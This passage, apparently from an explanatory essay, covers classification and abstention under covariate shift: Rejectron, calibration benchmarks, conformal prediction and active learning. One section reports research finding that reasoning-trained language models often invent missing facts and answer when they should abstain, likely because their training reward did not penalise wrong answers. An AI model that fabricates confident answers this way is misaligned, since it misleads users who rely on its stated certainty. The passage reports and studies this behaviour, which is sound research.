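Noisy labels require more questions. Suppose the two candidates in the running example are log-odds of 1.5x everywhere and log-odds that drop to zero beyond x = 3. At x = 4, they give class 1 probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.5. Each class 1 label there roughly doubles the odds in favour of the first candidate, so ten in a row favour it by about 1,000 to 1. A single class 0 label favours the second by about 200 to 1.

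This guarantee makes no assumption about how later inputs relate to earlier ones, so Taylor and colleagues consider it a model for settings where a single error could be catastrophic. But it assumes that one of the candidates is true. If the only candidates are straight lines, enough labels near zero will determine the slope, and the learner will answer at x = 4 without asking, even if the true line stops at 3. MIRI considers this assumption one of the method's main problems, because no rule on the list is likely to match the real world exactly.

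A longer list of candidate rules is more likely to include the true one, but it requires more abstentions. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient methods exist only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of rules or linear rules with few features. One extension works in some cases where no candidate is true, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

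Even a simple set of rules can make the learner abstain forever if the set is infinite. Suppose the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown point on a line. The next input can always fall between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1, so the learner has to abstain again and ask for the label. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even learning an interval on a line is impossible in this setting.

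### Using unlabelled test inputs to decide when to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. Their method, Rejectron, needs no assumption about how the test inputs relate to the training inputs, but it assumes that the true rule contains no noise and belongs to a known class of rules.

Rejectron first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and it rejects the inputs where they disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test set. Each round rejects more than this fraction, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. An ordinary training algorithm can do the search if it is given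 many copies of each training example and one copy of each remaining test input, labeled with the opposite of h's prediction.

Few errors remain when the search stops, because the true rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search would have continued.

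For example, suppose every rule gives label 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. If the training inputs between 0 and 3 all have label 1 and there are none beyond 3, the intervals from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 5 both fit. About 6% of the target inputs in the running example lie between 3 and 5, so with ε at 1.5% Rejectron would abstain there. But if the class contained only rules that switch from 0 to 1 at a single point, every rule that fit would give label 1 beyond 3, and Rejectron would answer. As with KWIK, the choice of rules determines which extrapolations the method accepts.

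Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2. With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues set

ε = √(8d · log(2n) / n) + 8 · log(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a fraction ε of source inputs and answers incorrectly on at most 2ε of target inputs. For intervals with δ = 0.05, these limits are 13% and 26% with n = 10,000 training inputs, and 1.5% and 3.1% with a million.

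The guarantee doesn't limit abstentions on the target in the same way, and no useful guarantee could, because a learner sometimes should reject nearly every target input. The fraction of target inputs rejected is at most ε plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target give to any set of inputs. In the running example this distance is 0.32, so with a million training inputs the limit is about 34%. If source and target don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the limit is useless.

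The importance weight gives a more detailed limit. The share of target inputs that are rejected and have a weight of at most Λ is no more than Λ · ε. With ε at 1.5%, the limit is 3.4% for inputs within 2 of zero and 22% for inputs within 3. Beyond 4, the weights exceed 200, so the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out.

This protection requires many more labels than ordinary learning. Without a shift, the error of a noise-free learner falls roughly in proportion to d/n, but the combined rate of target errors and source rejections falls in proportion to √(d/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a rate of 1% takes 10,000 · d labels instead of 100 · d. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do substantially better.

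Noise weakens the possible guarantee further. If the best rule in the class errs on a fraction η of source and target inputs, nobody can guarantee a combined rate below the order of √η. In the running example, η is about a quarter, so √η is about one half.

Rejectron also permits some errors that KWIK does not. If only one of a thousand test pictures shows an American tank in sunshine, the brightness rule and the tank rule disagree on 0.1% of the pictures. That is below any practical ε, so Rejectron may classify that picture and be wrong. It abstains on undetermined inputs when they come in groups, such as a cluster of lung scans that show a new disease.

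A second version, URejectron, ignores the training labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It works with any separately trained classifier, but it may reject more than necessary. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters only and tested on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. URejectron kept high accuracy, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

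Testable learning under distribution shift makes a single decision about the whole test set. The learner runs a test on the unlabelled inputs and either returns a classifier with a guaranteed error rate or refuses to return one. It must accept when source and target inputs have the same distribution, but it may refuse when they differ. This can be easier to compute than a decision for each input. But a hospital might get no answers for any of its patients because a few of them are children.

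Rejecting inputs one at a time has a different drawback, since the rejections may all fall on the same group. If a heart classifier abstains on every infant, they avoid its errors but also get none of its benefits. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this kind of imbalance and recommend responding to it by collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or by not using machine learning at all.

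### Abstention in language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know or by pointing out what is missing from a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 20 models abstain when they should, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion, concerned events after the model's training, or left out necessary information. For example, a question might ask for a dog's dose at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

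Many of these questions are ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. If the user never mentioned a dog's weight, more training examples wouldn't reveal it. Questions about recent events are closer to the problem of sparse data. The benchmark measures whether models decline to answer when they should, but only part of it tests models on inputs unlike the training data.

The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and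 early 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention recall fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help. Some of these questions came from standard tests with the background information removed, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Increasing s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

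The likely reason is the training reward, as Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect. They found that a separate series of models abstained less after a training stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. Chow's rule shows why this could happen. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, the threshold is zero, so a guess is always at least as good as abstaining. Adding a penalty for wrong answers to reasoning training would test this explanation.

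The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models carry internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain. At least some of these failures therefore arise in turning uncertainty into an answer, the step where any penalties for abstaining apply. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain, without causing many more refusals of answerable questions. They doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

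## Calibration where there are no labels to check it

Chow's rule leads to good decisions only if the classifier's probabilities are right, and the usual way to check probabilities is to compare them with labels. A hospital can hold back some labelled adult X-rays and see whether about 80% of the hearts given an 80% probability of being enlarged are in fact enlarged. But the hospital learns almost nothing from this check about whether the probabilities are right for children.

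Suppose again that the labels in the running example become coin tosses beyond 3. Logistic regression is at least 98.9% confident there but right only half the time, so its confidence is too high by about 0.49. Only 0.27% of source inputs lie that far out, so this overconfidence adds 0.0013 to the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the source. On the target it adds 0.066, about fifty times as much.

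Checking only the most confident predictions does not help much. Logistic regression is more than 93% confident about every input farther than 1.76 from zero. Of 1,000 held-out source examples, about 79 fall in this group, and two or three of those lie beyond 3. The coin tosses lower the group's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the source, which is less than the standard error of 2.2 points, and by 17 points on the target. With 10,000 held-out source examples, about 27 would lie beyond 3, enough to notice the problem if someone looks at that region separately.

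### Cautious predictions can be badly calibrated

A uniform prediction over two classes is calibrated only if half of the inputs that receive it belong to each class. If 2% of children have an enlarged heart, a classifier that gives every child a 50% probability is off by 48 percentage points, while one that gives every child 10%, the average label in the adult data, is off by 8. A uniform prediction can therefore be miscalibrated even though it limits the loss from a wrong prediction.

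Calibration also depends on which inputs we group together. If the line in the running example continues, nearly all labels above 3 are 1 and nearly all labels below −3 are 0. Predicting 0.5 throughout both tails is then calibrated overall, because the tails are equally common, but badly wrong in each tail. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note more generally in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it returns the overall label frequencies for every input. On shifted data, it would need the label frequencies of the target data, which a user without target labels doesn't know.

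Most experiments use a weaker measure called expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top label, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. A classifier that gives both labels 50% and picks one at random is right half the time, whatever the true frequencies. Its expected calibration error is therefore zero even on the children, for whom its 50% is off by 48 points. Log loss penalizes this error because it depends on the probability given to each input's true label.

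### What confidence costs

Whether a confident extrapolation has a lower log loss than a uniform prediction depends on how often its label is right. At x = 3, logistic regression gives class 1 a probability of 0.989. Its loss is 0.016 bits if the label is 1 and 6.51 bits if it is 0. If the label is 1 a fraction q of the time, the average loss is below 1 bit when

0.016q + 6.51(1 − q) < 1,

which requires q to be above about 0.85.

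The same calculation works for any log-odds L in favour of the named label. The loss is log₂(1 + e^(−L)) bits when the label is right and 1.44L bits more when it is wrong, so the prediction beats a uniform one if its error rate is below

(1 − log₂(1 + e^(−L))) / 1.44L.

| x | Probability of class 1 | Error rate this implies | Error rate at which it only ties with uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 18% | 33% |
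| 2 | 0.95 | 4.7% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.989 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.9975 | 0.25% | 12% |
| 8 | 0.999994 | 0.0006% | 5.8% |

The implied error rate falls exponentially with distance, but the break-even rate falls only in proportion to 1/L, so an extrapolation can be badly overconfident and still be better than a uniform prediction. For example, if the label at x = 3 is right 90% of the time, logistic regression makes nine times as many errors there as it implies, but its average loss is 0.67 bits, compared with 1 bit for the uniform prediction. A calibrated prediction of 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.47 bits. The robust classifier's prediction of 0.58 is harder to beat than the uniform one, and logistic regression does better at x = 3 only if its label is right more than 87% of the time.

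These thresholds are specific to log loss, which puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Under squared error, even completely certain predictions beat uniform ones if they are wrong less than a quarter of the time.

### An entropy bound for the robust classifier

The break-even rate is of little use to someone who cannot estimate the error rate. For the robust bias-aware classifier, however, Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015), in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction*, proved a limit on the target loss that a user can calculate from unlabelled inputs:

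E_trg[−Σ_y P(y|x) · log P̂(y|x)] ≤ E_trg[−Σ_y P̂(y|x) · log P̂(y|x)].

The left side is the expected log loss under the true label probabilities. The right side is the average entropy of the classifier's own predictions, which can be computed without labels. The bound holds if the true label probabilities satisfy the constraints on the adversary, meaning they reproduce the statistics of the source data.

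The proof starts from the classifier's worst-case loss over all the labelling rules that the constraints allow, and has three steps:

1. The worst-case loss stays the same if the adversary moves first, by the result on the order of play that underlies the robust classifier.
2. The predictor then copies the adversary's rule, so the worst-case loss is the highest entropy of any allowed rule, which is the entropy of the robust classifier's own predictions.
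3. The true rule is one of the allowed rules, so the loss under it cannot exceed the worst case.

If the statistics match exactly, the robust classifier's expected loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, because that loss depends on the true rule only through those statistics. In the running example, its predictions have an average entropy of 0.74 bits over the target, and its loss is also 0.74 bits if the line continues. If it is fitted to data in which the labels beyond 3 are coin tosses, both numbers are 0.75. The entropy of logistic regression's predictions does not track its loss. The entropy is about half a bit in both cases, while the loss rises from 0.52 to 1.06 bits.

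With finite data, the measured statistics differ from the true ones, so the constraints need slack. If the slack is wide enough to include the true statistics with probability 1 − α, the bound also holds with at least that probability. With 1,000 training points in the running example, the average of xy has a standard error of 0.021, so a slack of about 0.04 in each direction includes the true average with a probability of about 95%. More slack gives the adversary more freedom and raises the entropy, so the bound becomes more reliable but less informative.

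The bound is weaker than calibration because it concerns only an average over the target. At x = 1, the robust classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.90 when the true probability is 0.82. Its prediction has an entropy of 0.48 bits, but its expected loss is 0.72 bits. If the line continues, the classifier is underconfident at x = 3, where its entropy is 0.98 bits and its expected loss is 0.79 bits. These errors cancel in the average, so the bound guarantees nothing for a doctor who sees only patients near x = 1. A classifier calibrated on the target, by contrast, has an expected loss equal to its entropy within every group of inputs that receive the same prediction.

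A classifier can also satisfy the bound without being calibrated. If it predicts 50% for every child, its entropy and its loss are both 1 bit, whether 2% or 90% of the children have an enlarged heart.

The guarantee also depends on the input densities. Liu and colleagues warn that it will probably fail if the estimated density of the labelled data spreads too far beyond the actual examples, and that it does not apply to the real target if the target density is wrong. If the estimated density of the labelled data is too narrow, the predictions become needlessly close to uniform.

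### Calibration measured under growing shifts

Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration, but a temperature that is right for the source can be wrong for the target. With coin tosses beyond 3 in the running example, the best slope is 1.45 on the source and 0.53 on the target. A classifier with a slope of 1.5 needs almost no correction on the source, where the right temperature is 1.03, but needs a temperature of 2.8 on the target.

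In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of such methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements in the Criteo dataset, and created a shift by randomly replacing the values of categorical features. They fitted temperature scaling only on unshifted validation data, and each ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks with different random starts. The table gives the quartiles of expected calibration error over all the shifted test sets.

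| Dataset | Quartile | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | lower | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | upper | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | lower | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | upper | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | lower | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
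| | upper | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling helped on both image datasets, but ensembles did much better in the harder cases. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong shifts, so the advantage of ensembles does not seem to come from their size alone. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain. On the advertisements, temperature scaling was slightly worse than no correction, and the ensemble had no advantage in calibration, although its log loss was lower.

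Corrections fitted to source data can also fail on more recent networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that such corrections clearly improved the calibration of current image models under mild corruption, but sometimes worsened it under severe shifts. This can happen if a network is underconfident on its source data, because the correction then raises its confidence everywhere, including on shifted data where it is less accurate.

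The newest comparable measurements are of satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 16 fixed image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) and trained a penalised logistic regression on the features from each. They then added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Average accuracy over four datasets fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Expected calibration error averaged below 0.04 on clean images, but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders under the heaviest cloud. Almost every classifier became overconfident.

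Good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration under these shifts. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour bands, encoders trained on satellite images and those trained on everyday photographs had almost the same calibration error on clean images (0.023 and 0.024). Under medium cloud, the error rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' features changed less when an image was corrupted, and suggest that this is why confidence stayed high. Their evidence is a correlation, but the explanation fits the earlier examples of feature collapse.

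Neither temperature scaling nor an ensemble prevented the decline. The ensemble result does not contradict the 2019 findings, because these ensembles consisted of five linear classifiers on the same fixed features. Their members all used the same representation of a cloudy image, whereas ten separately trained networks can each represent it differently. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The Gaussian process had a linear kernel, because a more local one gave unstable results, so it does not return to its prior far from the data.

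Some of these shifts also remove the information a classifier needs. At the highest severity, clouds cover the entire image, and the heaviest sensor noise reduced average accuracy to 8%, close to chance. Lehmann and colleagues describe the corruptions as covariate shift only to the extent that the label can still be recovered from the image. Where it can't, the image doesn't support a confident answer, and the best prediction is the frequency of each class among the images being classified.

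### Methods designed for shifted data

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration methods on shifts that occur in practice. Their eight tasks included classifying chest X-rays from a different hospital, mammograms from other scanners and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained 420 models in total.

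For single networks, the most reliable remedy was to add images unrelated to the task to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data, even on medical images that look nothing like textures. The textures presumably raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. That would also explain why calibration on unshifted images often got worse.

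Training methods that discourage confidence, such as label smoothing and entropy regularisation, had a similar trade-off. Label smoothing moves a small share of each training label's probability to the other classes, and entropy regularisation rewards spread-out predictions. Together they gave the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks for networks without any later correction. They make the network less confident in general, without identifying which inputs are unfamiliar. This improves calibration if accuracy falls but can harm it if accuracy does not.

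Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature for each input, according to how far the classifier's internal features for that input lie from those for known examples. This is closer to what sparse regions require. It improved calibration considerably on mammograms, but had little effect on chest X-rays and worsened calibration on tissue slides when combined with some other methods.

Ensembles of three networks did better than single networks under shift, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues used. Calibrating each member before averaging and leaving out the textures worked best. The best results overall came from ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models.

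Labels from several training domains can provide direct evidence about a shift. Suppose the running example has a second domain with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 46 of every 1,000 inputs from it lie beyond 3, compared with two or three from the original domain. A separate calibration check on the second domain would quickly reveal coin tosses beyond 3, while a check on the original domain would not.

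In 2022, Yu and colleagues proposed learning how the best temperature varies between domains and using this to predict it for a new one. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires several labelled domains that already resemble the shifts in later use. For example, a hospital might find the best temperature for patients in their thirties, fifties and seventies, but predicting the temperature for three-year-olds from this trend would be another extrapolation.

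### Sets that contain every plausible label

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and does not need the classifier's probabilities to be correct. The set contains the true label with a chosen probability (the coverage), such as 90%, however poor the classifier is. The method needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. It gives each example a score that is high when the classifier's prediction fits the label badly, such as one minus the probability the classifier gave the true label.

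Without a shift, the score of a new example's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. With 100 calibration examples there are 101 possible ranks, so that score has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 91st smallest calibration score. The method therefore includes every label whose score is at or below that threshold.

Under covariate shift the places are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with the importance weight w(x). For a new input x, calibration example i receives the share

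w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)),

and the new input itself receives the remaining share, w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)). Its true label is unknown, so the method treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value at or below which the scores have a total share of at least 90%. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the threshold rises if the shift makes difficult inputs more common and falls if it makes easy ones more common.

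In the running example, w(3) is 14.6. The weights of 100 calibration points add up to 100 on average, so the share of a new input at x = 3 is

14.6 / (100 + 14.6) ≈ 0.13.

The calibration scores together have a share of only 0.87, so no finite threshold reaches 90%. The set must therefore contain both labels, which is the set-valued counterpart of a uniform prediction. Logistic regression's probability of 0.989 doesn't change this, because there is too little calibration data nearby to support it.

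With weights that add up to 100, every input more than about 2.9 from zero gets both labels, and these inputs make up 15% of the target. With 1,000 calibration points, this happens only beyond about 3.8, or for 6% of the target. Inputs very close to zero also get both labels, but because they are ambiguous, so you can't tell from the set alone why an input got both.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. The task was to predict a number, so the method returned intervals instead of sets of labels. They created a shift by resampling the test data and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test values on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. With weights estimated from unlabelled inputs, average coverage was 91.0%. This was a favourable case, with five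 features and a shift that logistic regression could represent exactly. Even so, a random forest, which is a more flexible estimator, sometimes produced infinite weights until the researchers limited its probabilities.

Like the entropy bound, the coverage guarantee is an average over target inputs. Suppose again that the labels for inputs beyond 3 are coin tosses, but that the calibration set is unlimited. The share of any single new input is then zero, so the threshold is finite everywhere. The method reaches 90% coverage by returning both labels for inputs within about 1.1 of zero and one label for all the others. Beyond 3, that one label is right only half the time. The smaller calibration set gave more protection there because the method didn't have enough evidence to exclude a label.

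No useful method can guarantee the chosen coverage at almost every individual input for every possible distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that intervals with this guarantee must have infinite expected length wherever single input values have probability zero.

The standard guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration data, so a hospital with an unlucky calibration set may get lower coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives limits on coverage for the particular calibration set a user has. These limits depend on the chi-squared divergence between target and source, which is E_src[w²] − 1, and on the average weight in the part of the target where weights are largest. Neither quantity requires the weights to have a maximum. But both are infinite in the running example, where the weights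 have an infinite second moment, so limits of this kind give no assurance.

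## What a few labels in a sparse region change

A hospital whose heart classifier was trained on thousands of labeled X-rays of adults could pay a radiologist to label twenty X-rays of children. How much so few labels change its predictions depends on how far the classifier generalizes from each one to other inputs.

### One label against the trend

Suppose the running example has 100 source points whose labels follow log-odds of 1.5x on average. We hold the intercept at zero to keep the arithmetic short. We then add one more point, at x = 3, with label 0. The fitted line gives that label a probability of 1.1%.

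The best slope for logistic regression makes the sum of x · (y − p) over the training points zero, where p is the predicted probability of class 1. The 100 source points contribute 100 · (0.265 − E_src[x · p]) and the new point contributes −3p, so the best slope is 1.22. The new point, one of 101, lowers the slope by almost a fifth because it lies far out and the classifier had given it a probability near 1 of being in class 1.

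With importance weights, the new point counts 14.6 times, as much as 29 points at zero. The slope falls to 0.40.

A local average instead predicts from the labels near x, weighting a training point at distance u by e^(−2u²). We also add one imaginary label of one half with weight 1 everywhere, so that predictions become uniform far from the data. The table gives the probability of class 1 before and after the new label. For the robust classifier, the density ratio does not change and θ falls from 1.56 to about 1.41.

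| x | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted | Local average | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.011 → 0.025 | 0.011 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.989 → 0.975 | 0.989 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.9975 → 0.992 | 0.9975 → 0.83 | 0.53 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.51 |

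Both versions of logistic regression have a single slope, so a label at 3 changes their predictions everywhere, even at −3. Giving the sparse region more weight makes the weighted version less accurate at x = 1, where it now predicts 0.60 even though dozens of labels support a probability of about 0.8. The local average changes mostly near the new label. Importance weights would not change that, because they leave the kernel unchanged in the formula Chen and colleagues use for kernel ridge regression.

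The robust classifier barely changes. Its training gradient contains no importance weights, so the new label shifts the measured average of xy a little and lowers θ a little. The user could also raise the estimate of the source density near 3, now that there is a labelled point there. If the estimate gains a normal bump of width 0.5 at the new point, r(3) rises from 0.068 to about 0.19. After refitting, the probability of class 1 at x = 3 rises to about 0.68, although the only label there is 0. This happens because the density ratio multiplies the one trend the classifier has fitted, so more data at 3 extends that trend further out. To follow the new label, the classifier would need a statistic that depends mainly on labels near 3, which a kernel can provide.

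The methods also differ in how many such labels it takes to change the predicted class. Two labels of 0 at x = 3 bring the local average there below one half. Importance-weighted logistic regression needs four, and the unweighted version needs 18, as does the robust classifier if its density ratio stays fixed.

Someone who considered only two rules, as in the earlier example of KWIK learning, would learn more from the single label. If they thought it equally likely that the line continues and that labels become coin tosses from x = 3 onwards, a label of 0 would make them 98% sure of the coin tosses. They would then predict about 0.51 at x = 3, and their prediction at x = 1 would not change.

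### Why a logistic learner asks the wrong questions

If labels are expensive, it matters which inputs people label. In the running example, only two or three of twenty inputs drawn at random from the target lie more than 3 from zero. In active learning, the learner picks inputs from an unlabelled pool to be labelled. The most common strategy is uncertainty sampling, which selects the input whose prediction has the highest entropy.

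The predictions of logistic regression have an entropy of 1 bit at x = 0, 0.69 bits at x = 1 and 0.025 bits at x = 4. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects inputs near the boundary for labeling and almost never selects those at x = 4, where a wrong prediction would do the most damage. When a model extrapolates confidently, this method rarely collects the labels that could correct it.

The 2015 study in which Liu and colleagues proved the entropy bound also shows this happening on artificial data with two features. The learner's first label was of one class, and its second, for the point at the bottom left, was a noisy label of the other. Logistic regression drew a boundary between the two points, and the learner used its remaining labels to refine it, although the data had no such boundary. After ten labels, the model was still confidently extending the false pattern to the rest of the pool.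 Logistic regression fits the complete dataset with a fairly small loss, so the choice of model did not cause the failure.

Two common precautions against this are to begin with a batch of random labels and to let the learner choose from only a small random part of the pool, such as ten inputs. Both make active learning more like random labelling, so they also reduce what it can gain. Liu and colleagues instead treat the problem as covariate shift, with the labelled inputs as the source and the whole pool as the target. Because the learner chooses inputs without seeing their labels, the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same even though the labelled inputs become unrepresentative of the pool.

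This makes the robust classifier a natural choice of learner. In the running example, its entropy rises to almost 1 bit at x = 4, so uncertainty sampling requests labels in the sparse region. The entropy bound gives another reason to label points there, because lowering the classifier's average entropy also lowers the limit on its loss. The strategy still wastes some labels, though, because the classifier is just as uncertain about the ambiguous input at x = 0.

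### Twenty labels on four datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on four small datasets from the UCI repository. They split each dataset 30 times at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and measured log loss after each of the first 20 labels. Six learners combined an ordinary, importance-weighted or robust classifier with either random or uncertainty sampling, starting from one random label. A seventh used the robust classifier but chose the input with the highest ratio of pool density to labelled density to label next.

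The last column of the table compares the two active logistic learners with ordinary logistic regression on random labels.

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Task | Log loss of the active logistic learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 150 | Setosa or another species | significantly worse for all 20 labels |
| Seed | 7 | 210 | type 1 or another type | significantly worse for all 20 labels |
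| Banknote | 4 | 1,372 | class 0 or class 1 | worse for the first 10 labels |
| E. coli | 8 | 336 | cytoplasm or another location | no high loss at the start |

On three of the four datasets, choosing which inputs to label by uncertainty was at first worse than choosing them at random. Liu and colleagues explain that the learners had to exhaust the inputs that fit their incorrect assumptions before they reached any that contradicted them. On E. coli, the pattern in the early labels held for the rest of the data, so extrapolating it did no harm.

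The robust classifier with uncertainty sampling had a loss below 1 bit from the first label on all four datasets. It performed better than or comparably to every other method throughout, and had the lowest error rate at almost every stage. Scaling down confidence does not change which label is more probable, so the lower error rate must come at least partly from the labels chosen by uncertainty sampling.

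Exploring the sparse regions regardless of the predictions did not work as well. The learner that did this, by following the density ratio, was not significantly better than a robust classifier given labels for randomly chosen points. On the E. coli data, both versions of logistic regression with randomly chosen points had overtaken that robust classifier by the twentieth label, because caution doesn't help when the pattern also holds in the sparse regions.

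These were small problems with at most eight features, and the researchers reduced the dimension of Seed and E. coli further before estimating densities. They also adjusted the penalties for the weighted and robust methods on Banknote and E. coli, where the density ratios were extreme. With many features, the density ratio makes nearly every unlabelled input look maximally uncertain, so uncertainty sampling has little basis for choosing among them.

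### How many source labels one target label replaces

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, worked out how much a target label is worth when labelled source data already exist. The answer depends on how thin the source is where the target has its inputs, which they measure by a number γ called the transfer exponent. Scale distances so that the largest is 1. Then γ is the smallest number for which, with some constant C, every ball of radius r around a target input satisfies

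P_src(ball) ≥ C · r^γ · P_trg(ball).

If the importance weight never exceeds some limit, γ is 0. If the target is spread evenly over an interval but the source density falls linearly to zero at one point, γ is 1. If the source doesn't cover part of the target, as when the source has only adults and the target includes infants, γ is infinite.

They also describe the labelling rule by two numbers. The first, α, is at most 1 and measures how smoothly the probability of a label changes with the input. The second, β, is larger when fewer target inputs have nearly even odds. With d features and a target that fills its space fairly evenly, the error in excess of the best possible classifier's shrinks at the rate

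(n_src^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_trg)^(−(β + 1)/d₀), where d₀ = 2 + d/α.

Here n_src and n_trg are the numbers of source and target labels. Kpotufe and Martinet proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems of this kind, and that a simple nearest-neighbour classifier achieves it. The classifier pools both sets of labels without weighting them and takes a majority vote among the k labelled points closest to the new input.

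The sum in the brackets converts source labels into an equivalent number of target labels, and that number shrinks as γ grows. When α, β and d all equal 1, 10,000 source labels convert as follows.

| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent number of target labels | Effect on the rate of adding 100 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | error falls by under 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | error falls by 6% |
| 3 | 100 | error falls by 37% |
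| infinite | 1 | error falls by 95% |

A hundred labelled X-rays of children would add almost nothing if the adult data already covered such images well, but would account for most of the classifier's accuracy on them if it did not. The lower limit on the error applies even to a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so no number of unlabelled X-rays of children can improve the rate at which the error falls as labels are added.

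Transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other. If the source fills a cube evenly and the target lies on a flat slice through it, γ is 1 and the source labels help. If the roles are reversed, γ is infinite, because the labelled slice leaves the rest of the cube without labels. Many older measures of the difference between two distributions are symmetric, so they give the same value in both directions.

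The rate leaves out constants, which can matter more than the exponent in a sparse region. The theory requires a bounded input space, so suppose we cut off the running example at 5 on either side. The maximum importance weight is then nearly 6,000, γ is 0, and judging by the rate alone, source labels are as good as target labels. But that holds only once there is enough source data to fill the tails. With 1,000 source points, hardly any lie beyond 3, and a few target labels there would still help a great deal.

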